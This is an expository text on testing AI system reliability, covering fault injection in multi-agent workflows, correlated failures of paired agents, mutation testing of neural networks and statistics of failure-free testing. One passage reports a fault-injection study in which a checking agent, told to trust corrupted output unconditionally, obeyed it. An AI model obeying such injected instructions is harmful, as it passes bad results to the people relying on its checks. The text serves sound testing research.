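| Workflow | Request lost (%) | Tool result lost (%) | Evidence lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
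| Flat | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

A lost tool result did limited damage because the worker was still using its tools and could get the information again. In the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 82 of 110 runs received a later result, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later result failed. The worker had stopped using tools by the time it handed over its evidence, so evidence lost at that point was lost permanently unless it could arrive by another route.

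The flat workflow did better partly because the injector damaged only the evidence sent through the verifier, while the direct route carried a copy from before the damage. A second route helps only if the fault leaves it intact. In a smaller test where the same fault reached every route, all 18 flat runs and all 18 sequential runs failed.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and suppresses duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. Of 106 failures without protection, the first kind alone fixed 68 percent and the second alone fixed the remaining 32 percent. Resending a corrupted message delivers the same wrong information, so the evidence check has to get a fresh copy from the source. The check stopped working when the fault also damaged the fresh copies.

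### How other injection tools compare

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or redirecting messages. Their robustness score is

RS = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without it.

MetaGPT, a system whose agents write code together, scored above 93 percent when messages were duplicated, looping or misdirected. These faults didn't remove or change any content, and MetaGPT automatically discards duplicates and filters messages by role, so this result can be consistent with the heavy losses that Zhou and colleagues found. MetaGPT also scored above 90 percent when a message was missing important information, because its agents could find it in a shared store, which agrees with the benefit of a second route.

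The worst fault was an instruction for a checking agent to trust another agent's output unconditionally, while the injector put errors into that output. MetaGPT's score fell to zero. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, the score was 6 percent with GPT-5 and 71 percent with the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answer. The same tendency could lead DeepSeek-V3 to ignore a correct instruction, so this result is a poor reason to choose a less obedient model.

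Some of the low scores are weak evidence about recovery. One fault replaces "sort by revenue descending" with "organize the data appropriately", and no agent can reliably infer the original request from the replacement. Jia and colleagues also ran each condition only once. If an agent has a 0.6 probability of completing each task, rerunning the tasks it completed the first time would give a score of about 60 percent even without a fault.

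AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, damages the replies that agents receive from the language model itself. It offers 65 fault configurations, and its developers tested it on five agent systems with four models. They report that success rates fell by up to about 50 percentage points, and that the most noticeable faults were not the most harmful. Truncated and empty replies spread through the systems silently, and attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3 percent of the time. This fits the high rate of silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found for incomplete messages.

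### Agents that fail together

Developers often add a second agent to check the first or to serve as a backup. If each agent fails on 19 percent of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on about 3.6 percent of tasks (0.19 × 0.19). But the second agent is often the same model with a different prompt, so it may make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each agent fails on 190 of 1,000 tasks, and that 180 of these are the same tasks.

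| | If failures were independent | With 180 shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 36 | 180 |
| At least one fails | 344 | 200 |
| Both succeed | 656 | 800 |

If only one agent needs to succeed, multiplying the failure rates predicts 36 system failures, but there are actually 180. The backup prevents only 10 of the first agent's 190 failures. If both agents must succeed, as in a chain, multiplying the success rates predicts 656 successes instead of the actual 800. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

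In this example, both agents fail on 180 of the 200 tasks on which at least one fails, or 90 percent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the same overlap between two agents using the same Mistral model, in a study of 18,000 trials in which one agent passed its work to another. Had the agents failed independently at their success rate of about 61 percent, the overlap would have been about 24 percent. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent can cause the second to fail. But using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association. Using one from a different company made no clear further difference.

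Different companies' models can make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, from Google and Writer, that have no publicly known connection but gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors.

A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, while the best model reached 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. The vote-counting software can also fail, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding agents cannot bring the whole system's failure rate below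 that of the software.

Separate failure rates can't show how much two agents' failures overlap. If each fails on 190 of 1,000 tasks, they could both fail on anywhere from 0 to 190 of the same tasks. Running both agents on the same tasks and counting the joint failures measures the overlap directly, although Bhardwaj and colleagues limit such a result to the task mix, model versions and agent arrangement tested.

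The mix of tasks affects how often two agents fail on the same task, even if they are built on unrelated models. Suppose two agents each fail independently on 10 percent of familiar tasks and also fail on every unfamiliar one. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are unfamiliar, each agent fails on 190, and both fail on the same 109 (9 familiar and 100 unfamiliar). If 300 are unfamiliar, both fail on 307 (7 familiar and 300 unfamiliar), although neither agent has changed.

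## Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Fault injection results apply to a system in use only if the injected faults act like real ones. Harlan Mills's estimate of undiscovered bugs depended on a similar assumption. For learned models, most of the evidence on this question comes from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults to check how well a set of tests catches them.

### Planting small faults

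In ordinary software, an engineer copies a program many times and makes one small change in each copy, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Each altered copy is a mutant. The engineer runs the tests on every mutant and counts it as detected if any result differs from the original program's. Then

mutation score = mutants detected / all mutants.

For example, a function that checks for leap years might be tested on 1900, 2023 and 2024. One mutant ignores the special rule for century years, and the test for 1900 detects it. Another never accepts a century year, and a third checks for divisibility by 2 instead of 4. Both give the right answer for all three test years, so the mutation score, the share of mutants detected, is 1/3. Adding 2000 and 2022 to the tests raises it to 1.

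When engineers use mutants to stand in for real bugs, they rely on the coupling effect, a 1978 hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch more complex ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite support for it from Java projects and Google's production code. They believe their study is the first to check it for neural networks.

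### Why one trained copy is not enough

Retraining a network changes some of its answers even when the data and code stay the same. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of such networks disagreed on about a quarter of ordinary test images. Under the rule for ordinary software, a retrained network would therefore count as a detected mutant even if nobody had injected a fault.

*DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical rule that avoids this. The tester trains the original and the mutant several times each, usually 20, and counts the mutant as detected if the difference between the two groups' accuracies is statistically significant and not negligibly small.

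Suppose a team trains five copies of a sign classifier and five copies of each of two mutants. Mutant A trains for slightly less time, and mutant B trains on data with some wrong labels.

| Copy | Original (%) | Mutant A (%) | Mutant B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| 4 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| 5 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Average | 92.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 |

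Mutant A's average is 0.2 points lower than the original's, but by a t-test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40 percent of the time, so the test set doesn't detect the mutant. For mutant B, the difference is 1.2 points and the probability is below 0.1 percent, so the test set does detect it. A team that trained only one copy of each might have happened to get the original's third copy and mutant A's fourth, and concluded that the fault improved the classifier.

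### Before or after training

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks in *DeepMutation*. They planted some faults before training, for example by mislabelling or deleting training data or by removing a layer in the training program, then retrained the network. They planted others directly in the trained network. Common changes of this kind include shuffling weights, swapping two units, and setting a unit's output to zero. The last of these looks more like a defective GPU than a programmer's mistake. Ma and colleagues stated that they designed their faults to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human mistakes.

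DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, plants faults only before training and takes them from real cases. Its developers started from a taxonomy based on GitHub issues, Stack Overflow posts and interviews with experts. They derived 35 kinds of fault and implemented 24, including wrong labels, a learning rate that is too low, and an unsuitable loss function.

When a fault has an adjustable strength, DeepCrime searches for the weakest version that the tests detect. In an example from Riccio and colleagues, the fault is deleting part of the training data, up to 99 percent. The damage is detectable on the training data itself once 10 percent is deleted, but on the test set only once 25 percent is deleted. The test set's score for this fault is (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.10) = 0.83.

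Riccio and colleagues also built a tool that generates new inputs to catch mutants the test set misses. When they left one mutant out of this process, the enlarged test set detected it 82 percent of the time on average. But the omitted mutants also came from DeepCrime, so the result doesn't show that the new tests would catch real faults.

Planting faults before training is slow because every mutant has to be trained. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with altering a finished network, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. Altering the finished network took less than 49 minutes, while DeepCrime, which plants faults before training, took more than 123 hours. The extra time is justified only if DeepCrime's mutants are more realistic.

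### A comparison with 86 real faults

To compare injected faults with real ones, Ahmed and colleagues started with 221 real faults from four public collections. They kept the 86 that they could reproduce, that affected a classification task, and that changed the model's behaviour without crashing it. Of these, 19 are in training data, such as missing values and duplicates, and 67 are in training programs. Real faults are hard to obtain. In an earlier study they cite, only about 3 percent of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow could be reproduced.

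For each fault, they trained the faulty version and the repaired version five times. They then made mutants of the repaired version, using DeepCrime before training and DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, on the finished networks. For each test input *t*, they recorded the share of copies in which the repaired model was right and the altered one wrong. Call this share mₜ for the mutant and fₜ for the real fault. The two measures of realism are

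coupling = Σ min(mₜ, fₜ) / Σ mₜ and overlap = Σ min(mₜ, fₜ) / Σ max(mₜ, fₜ).

Here is an invented example with four inputs.

| Input | Mutant (mₜ) | Real fault (fₜ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The smaller values in each row add up to 0.6, and so do the mutant's values, so the coupling is 1. Every input that exposes the mutant exposes the real fault at least as often. But the larger values in each row add up to 2.0, so the overlap is 0.3. The mutant reproduces less than a third of the real fault's effects, and a test set without inputs 1 and 2 would miss the mutant while still catching the fault.

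For each real fault, Ahmed and colleagues compared the median scores of three groups of mutants. The table shows how often each group came first.

| Where the faults were planted | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56 of 86 | 64 of 86 |
| In the finished network, default strength | 9 of 86 | 1 of 86 |
| In the finished network, increasing strength | 21 of 86 | 21 of 86 |

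These counts are somewhat biased towards DeepCrime, because Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for the mutants planted before training. For seven of the faults, both measures were close to zero, often because nearly every version of the model had the same perfect accuracy. Statistical tests on the medians, which don't depend on the tie rule, still favoured planting faults before training, with medium to large effects.

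DeepCrime's faults are more realistic than changes to finished networks, but they still don't closely resemble real faults. Most of its kinds of fault had a median coupling above 0.5, but their median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. For changes to finished networks, the best kinds reached a coupling of about 0.5 and an overlap just under 0.2. Faults in data were the hardest to imitate, and no group of mutants came close to reproducing one, so mutants from either tool are poor substitutes for the failed joins and wrong units that break data pipelines.

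Some of DeepCrime's advantage may also come from retraining itself. A network can label a hard picture differently each time it is retrained. The models with real faults and DeepCrime's mutants were all retrained, so they may misclassify some of the same hard pictures regardless of the planted fault. Mutants made from an already trained network keep most of its original answers. Removing the validation data was one of the highest-ranked faults for coupling, even though developers normally use that data to monitor training, not to fit the weights. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which reduces the variation from retraining but may not remove it. Retraining unchanged networks as a control would show how much coupling and overlap arise without any fault.

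### Selecting better mutants

Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, tried to reduce computation by dropping the least useful of DeepCrime's mutants. They measured realism by overlap and added a measure of resistance, which is high if few inputs detect a mutant and those inputs detect few other mutants. Resistance matters because an engineer learns little about the test set from a mutant that almost any input detects.

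Resistance and realism were largely independent. In each of three collections of faults, between about a fifth and a quarter of the mutants were at or above the median on both, and chance alone would give a quarter. The team grouped the settings for planting faults into 123 families and kept the 51 in which at least a quarter of the mutants met both conditions. When they applied this selection to a fourth collection, which they had not used to make it, the number of mutants fell by 55.6 percent, from 4,939 to 2,194, while the medians for resistance and realism barely changed.

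Keeping 2,194 mutants at random would probably also have left the medians about the same. The better evidence for the method is the modest rise in the share of mutants that were good on both measures, from 22.1 to 26.6 percent. But the number of these mutants fell from roughly 1,090 to 580, so the method discarded almost half of them.

Which faults to select also depends on what they will be used for. Changing the number of training rounds was one of the most realistic kinds of fault in the 2025 study, but the 2026 selection excluded it, presumably because such mutants are often easy to detect. An engineer who needs substitutes for real faults, for example to test a repair tool, would do better to select for realism alone.

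### Neuron coverage

Mutation testing requires many altered models. Neuron coverage is a cheaper way to judge a test set, because it requires only the original one. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. For a chosen threshold,

neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one test input / all units.

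If a network has 1,000 units and a set of 50 pictures pushes 900 of them above the threshold at least once, coverage is 90 percent. The tester needs no labels to compute this. *DeepTest* used the same idea in its search for combined image changes.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite three studies in which coverage of units or layers did not correlate significantly with the number of mistakes or faults a test set revealed. One reason is that a few ordinary pictures can activate most of the units. Another is that meaningless images also activate units, so a tester can raise coverage with pictures no camera would produce. Retraining on high-coverage pictures wouldn't necessarily make a network more robust. Mintun and colleagues found that the benefit of altered training images depends on how closely they resemble the later corruption, and neuron coverage doesn't measure that resemblance.

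Supporters of neuron coverage can reply that a low score is still informative. If a unit outputs zero for every test picture, a mistake in its outgoing weights can't affect any test result, much as a bug can't show up in a line of code that never runs. This is a good reason to add tests when coverage is low, but it doesn't justify trusting a test set because its coverage is high.

Newer measures compare test inputs with the training data. To compute surprise coverage, testers measure how far each test input's activations are from those of the training inputs, divide the range of distances into intervals, and calculate the share of intervals that contain at least one test input. A test set full of typical inputs scores poorly, however many units it activates.

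### Predicting which faults a test set will find

TEASMA, the method that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues propose, uses such scores to predict what share of a network's faults a test set would detect. It first takes the training pictures that the network gets wrong, groups them by their visual features, and treats each group as one fault. A set of pictures detects a fault if it contains at least one picture from that group. TEASMA then draws many subsets of the training data, computes the score and the share of faults detected for each, and fits a curve that predicts the share from the score. An engineer can use this curve to estimate the share for an unlabelled test set before paying anyone to label it.

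There are several ways to compute a neural network's mutation score, and the resulting scores can differ widely. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four pictures of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant misclassifies the first two pictures, and another misclassifies all four.

- By the ordinary rule, the pictures detect both mutants, and the score is 1.
- DeepMutation counts the classes in which each mutant makes a mistake. There are two for one mutant and three for the other, out of ten classes each, so the score is 5/20 = 0.25.
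- Averaging the share of mutants that each picture detects gives (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

Across eight combinations of network and image collection, DeepMutation's version had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the share of faults detected. The correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 for the ordinary rule and was below 0.1 for the average per picture. Subset size probably explains much of this pattern. A larger subset contains more kinds of mistake and covers more classes, but its average per picture stays about the same.

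The curves also varied greatly between networks. Test sets with a mutation score of 0.8 detected 20 percent of the faults in one network and 80 percent in another, so a fixed target such as 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing for every network. With a separate curve for each network, predictions from mutation scores had a typical error of 9 percentage points on new test pictures, compared with 17 for the best version of surprise coverage. Changes to finished networks are less realistic than DeepCrime's, but they were good enough for these predictions because TEASMA measures how they relate to the network's mistakes and doesn't depend on their resembling real faults.

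TEASMA assumes that the training and test data have similar distributions, and its experiments excluded severe shifts. To check their predictions, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assigned each mistake on a test image to the nearest fault group from the training data. They would therefore have counted a new kind of mistake, such as one caused by fog, as one of the existing faults.

### Failures that no tool injects

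Mutants imitate faults in a model's training data, training program or weights, but AI systems also fail for other reasons. In 2024, Yu and colleagues compared the kinds of failure recorded in earlier studies with the kinds that injection tools could simulate. The table gives their results for three parts of an AI system.

| Part of the system | Kinds of failure recorded | Kinds that some tool could inject | Kinds left out |
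|---|---|---|---|
| Service that users reach | 9 | 7 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
| Model and its training | 10 | 10 | None |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | 6 | 2 | Misused functions, wrong configuration, slow performance, defective code |

The full coverage reported for models needs qualifying, because Yu and colleagues count a kind of failure as covered if a tool can inject something of that kind, whether or not the result resembles a real case. They list poor data quality as covered by DeepMutation and DeepCrime, yet in the comparison with 86 real faults, mutants imitated data faults worst. For frameworks, the tools mostly flip bits or overwrite numbers, which only crudely imitates a wrongly implemented algorithm. Tools can also become outdated. TensorFI, for example, works with TensorFlow 1 but not TensorFlow 2.

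The table counts kinds of failure, not how often each occurs, so one missing kind could account for many failures. Anthropic's three serving bugs in 2025 involved misrouted requests and defective code, which resemble the kinds that the fault injection tools for services left out.

Some later experiments base their faults on observed failures instead of choosing convenient ones. Leest and colleagues do this for pipeline faults, and Iannillo and colleagues do it for tool faults. AgentChaos covers damaged replies from a language model, which the cloud-computing tools in the 2024 survey were not built to inject. These projects narrow the gap between injected and real faults for data pipelines and agents, but none injects framework misconfigurations or misuse of library functions.

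### What a high mutation score means under shift

A mutation score measures how well a test set detects mutants, not how accurate the model is. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 400 of 1,000 foggy frames. An input can detect a mutant only if the original model gets it right, so those 400 frames don't count. If the other 600 detect every mutant, the test set gets a perfect score of 1, even though the classifier misreads 40 percent of the foggy frames. Fog is also not a fault in the model, and no mutant represents it.

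If the frames come from clear weather, a high score supports the narrower claim that they would probably have revealed any one of the planted faults if it had been present in training at a strength the tests can detect. Extending the claim from planted faults to real ones requires strong coupling between the two, but coupling is only moderate for typical mutants. Extending it to fog requires evidence that a fault which does no visible harm in clear weather does none in fog either. That should not be assumed, because D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks that were almost equally accurate on ordinary images but often differed by several points on heavily pixelated ones.

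Engineers can check this directly by taking the mutants that the clear frames missed and running them on labelled foggy frames. If some of them do clearly worse than the original on the foggy frames, the clear frames are not an adequate test for faults that matter in fog. They would also have to compare the mutants with several retrained copies of the unchanged classifier, since retraining alone could change its accuracy in fog by a few points.

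## How much testing does a stated failure rate require?

Fault injection can show which faults a set of tests would detect, but not how often a system will fail in use. To estimate that, engineers have to run the system on demands like those it will meet and count the failures. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as a sign to read, a request to answer or a mile to drive. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn at random from its operational profile. For a critical system, this probability should be so small that even a long test may produce no failures, and the tester then has to decide how much evidence a failure-free test provides.

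### A test with no failures

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below some limit, the tester chooses n so that a system at the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ per demand takes about 30,000 demands with no failures. For 99 percent confidence, it takes about 46,000. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one failure, 95 percent confidence takes about 47,000.

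Some real targets are within this range. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The target was 10⁻⁴ for its hard-wired secondary protection system and an easier 10⁻³ for the software-based primary system.

At 95 percent confidence, a system that doesn't meet the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. This is different from the probability that a passing system meets the limit, which also depends on how many of the systems tested are bad. Suppose 100 companies submit systems, and one system is excellent while the other 99 have failure rates just above the limit of 10⁻⁴. The excellent one passes, and so do about five of the others, so about five of the six passing systems don't meet the limit.

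Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driving in a 2016 study. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the RAND method requires 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate, to show with 95 percent confidence that an automated vehicle is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If the developers changed the software in the meantime, it would no longer be clear which version of the vehicle the results applied to.

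### Targets beyond the reach of testing

A common target for flight-critical systems is one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the same formula, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

Two papers from 1993, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing alone cannot establish such "ultra-high" reliability. Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a clean record predicts. If an assessor begins by treating all failure rates r as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

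∫ e⁻²ʳᵗ dr / ∫ e⁻ʳᵗ dr = (1/2t) / (1/t) = 1/2,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. A year of perfect operation therefore gives only an even chance of a second perfect year.

Redundancy could reduce the testing required if failures are independent. Two separately written programs that each fail once in 30,000 hours would then both fail in the same hour about once in 10⁹ hours. Butler and Finelli objected that independence is itself an assumption, and that checking it at such low rates would take as much testing as the original claim. Paired AI agents have shown overlapping failures, so this concern applies in practice.

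In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that some targets will remain too high to verify, so they look for ways to combine test results with other evidence, such as verification of a simple backup system that can bring a vehicle to a safe stop.

### One system, two failure rates

A failure rate belongs to a system and a profile together. If demands come in several kinds, then

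overall failure rate = Σ (share of demands of kind i) × (failure rate on kind i).

Take a system that fails on one ordinary demand in 10,000 and one unusual demand in ten. If 0.1 percent of demands are unusual, its overall rate is

0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴.

If 5 percent are unusual, the rate is

0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻³.

The same system now fails about 25 times as often, although nothing inside it has changed.

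A clean test record can hide this sensitivity. Suppose another system passes 30,000 demands drawn from the profile with 0.1 percent unusual ones. Only about 30 of those demands were unusual, and a system that fails on 9.5 percent of unusual demands still has a 5 percent chance of handling 30 in a row. If it never fails on ordinary ones, it really does meet the claimed limit of 10⁻⁴ under the tested profile. Under the profile with 5 percent unusual demands, it fails on 0.48 percent of all demands, nearly 50 times the limit. (Bounds that hold across a range of changed distributions need other methods.)

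*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) states that a test is valid only if each test case is as likely to occur in the test as in real operation. What counts as a case depends on the software. For a program that reads all its inputs once and then stops, a case is one set of values. For a controller, it is a sequence of changing values, because the controller's response may depend on earlier ones. A tester who feeds single photographs to a system that tracks signs over several seconds is therefore sampling the wrong kind of case, even if the photographs closely match the road.

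### From the effect of a fault to a failure rate

Fault injection sets the share of faulty demands artificially, so its results are conditional. The overall rate is

P(failure) = P(fault) × P(failure | fault) + P(no fault) × P(failure | no fault).

Suppose an agent fails on 60 percent of tasks when a tool breaks and on 2 percent when all tools work. The agent fails on 2.1 percent of tasks overall if a tool breaks during one task in 1,000, and on 7.8 percent if a tool breaks during one task in ten. An injection experiment would give the same 60 percent failure rate in both cases.

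The separation can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose engineers cut a vehicle's camera signal on 300 test journeys and the vehicle stops safely every time. They can then claim with 95 percent confidence that a lost signal leads to a failure at most 1 percent of the time. If maintenance records show, also with 95 percent confidence, that the signal drops out on at most one journey in 10,000, the engineers can claim with at least 90 percent confidence that lost signals cause a failure on at most one journey in a million. Without injection, they would need millions of ordinary journeys to reach a similar bound.

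The result covers only one kind of fault, and it requires the artificial signal loss to resemble real signal losses. It also depends on maintenance records, which developers of AI agents mostly lack. Pan and colleagues note that recent agent experiments mostly use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed, and that the mechanisms they identify need field observations before they can support failure-rate estimates.

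### Choosing the demands most likely to fail

Importance sampling applies the same idea to inputs. The tester draws dangerous demands more often than they occur in use, then corrects for this with the same kind of weights that adjust old labelled data for a population change. Each demand x has weight P_use(x) / P_test(x), where the tester chooses P_test. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed demands divided by the number of demands tested.

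Suppose 0.1 percent of demands are unusual, and the system fails on one in ten of those and one in ten million ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is about 10⁻⁴. A plain random test of 10,000 demands has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures. If the tester makes half of the 10,000 demands unusual, about 500 of the unusual ones will fail. The tester weights each of these failures by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴, with a standard error of about 4 percent. A plain random test would need more than five million demands to be as precise.

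The gain depends on knowing where the failures are. A failure on an ordinary demand in this test has a weight of about 2, so it counts as much as 1,000 failures on unusual ones. Suppose the system failed on one ordinary demand in 10,000, as in the earlier example. The 5,000 ordinary demands would most likely produce no failures, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. A single ordinary failure would triple that estimate. Making half the demands unusual is practically no better here than plain random testing.

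The weights cannot correct for conditions the tester never samples. Suppose another 0.05 percent of demands involve signs lit by an emergency vehicle's flashing lights, and the system misreads half of them. These failures add 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to the true rate. If the simulator cannot produce flashing lights, the estimate is still 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 4 percent, while the true rate is 3.5 times as high. The standard error reflects only the variation among the demands in the test.

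A language model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of an unwanted answer separately for each query. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them extrapolate from a small evaluation to a much larger deployment. They report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the evaluation, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

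This avoids guessing in advance which queries are dangerous, but the later queries must come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A forecast based on ordinary users' queries wouldn't cover people who deliberately search for a prompt that causes a failure.

### Adversarial examples weighted by use

Knowledge of the profile also changes what a robustness test can contribute. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They then calculate

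p = Σ oᵢ eᵢ,

where oᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell, weighted by how often they occur, that the classifier gets wrong.

An attack or a verifier can settle whether a cell contains any wrong answers, but the estimate here depends on the proportion that are wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and distinguishes debug testing, which looks for as many adversarial examples as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often the system will fail. A thousand adversarial examples in a cell whose images no camera ever produces add nothing to p, but a few near a very common picture, sometimes called operational adversarial examples, may matter a great deal. Weighting cells by how often their inputs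 occur suits a system without attackers, because someone who designs an adversarial sticker doesn't draw inputs from the operational profile.

The demonstration in the original paper uses a classifier that sorts points on a square into two classes. In the available data, points from different classes were always at least 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide, and assumed that each cell has a single correct label. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell from the density of the data, and the share of inputs misclassified there by sampling points inside the cell. To be cautious, they counted the classifier as always wrong in any cell that contained data points from both classes.

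Empty cells, which contain no labelled points, are harder to handle. The method treats the classifier's most frequent answer in such a cell as the correct label, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong appears to have no errors. Shifted inputs are likely to land in these empty cells.

The method also assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile, but developers often balance their training data so that rare classes are well represented. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the size of the input. A greyscale picture of 100 × 100 pixels, with each pixel's range split in two, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells. Zhao and colleagues describe their solutions to these problems as preliminary compromises, so the formula is more useful for showing what a reliability claim requires than for certifying an image classifier.

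### Starting from what engineers already know

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if nothing were known about the vehicle before road testing, but engineers also have simulations, inspections and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road tests, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when the data contain no failures, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the result.

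Conservative Bayesian inference, an approach dating from 2011, needs only a few statements about the prior. It gives the lowest confidence that would result from any prior consistent with them. For the prior in the road-testing paper, Zhao and colleagues assume that the assessor is sure the fatality rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines can always fail, and has confidence θ that it is no higher than an engineering goal ε.

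When the vehicle has driven n miles without a fatality, the worst distribution has only two points. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above the limit p. The confidence that the vehicle meets the limit is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the limit is the human fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the goal is a hundred times lower. With 90 percent prior confidence in the goal, 69 million miles are enough. A vehicle at the goal gets through them without a fatality 99 percent of the time, and one just above the limit does so 47 percent of the time. The confidence is therefore

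0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95.

With only 10 percent prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

In the favourable case, most of the confidence comes from the prior. The assessor was already 90 percent sure that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the road test only raises the confidence of meeting a much weaker limit to 95 percent. A company that wants to save 200 million miles this way has to justify the 90 percent, probably with evidence about backup systems simple enough to verify. No amount of driving can justify a limit stricter than ε, because the assessor's two statements are consistent with a rate that is never better than ε.

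The method is more practical for less demanding targets. For an offshore rig inspection robot with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a limit of 10⁻³, 90 percent prior confidence reduces the required failure-free miles from about 3,000 to fewer than 1,000.

### When one test resembles the next

All these figures assume that tests are independent. A sign classifier that processes ten frames a second gets through 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, perhaps none of them showing fog. Software failures often cluster because inputs change gradually and may stay for a while in a region where the program fails. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and cause more failures.

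Salako and Zhao describe such clusters with two numbers, the overall failure probability p and the probability λ that a failure follows another failure. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the probability of n failure-free demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10⁻⁴ and λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. New runs then start only about once in 100,000 demands, so the tester needs about 300,000 failure-free demands instead of 30,000. If λ is 1, the system either always succeeds or always fails, so repeating the same kind of test adds no information. A system with p = 10⁻⁴ then passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

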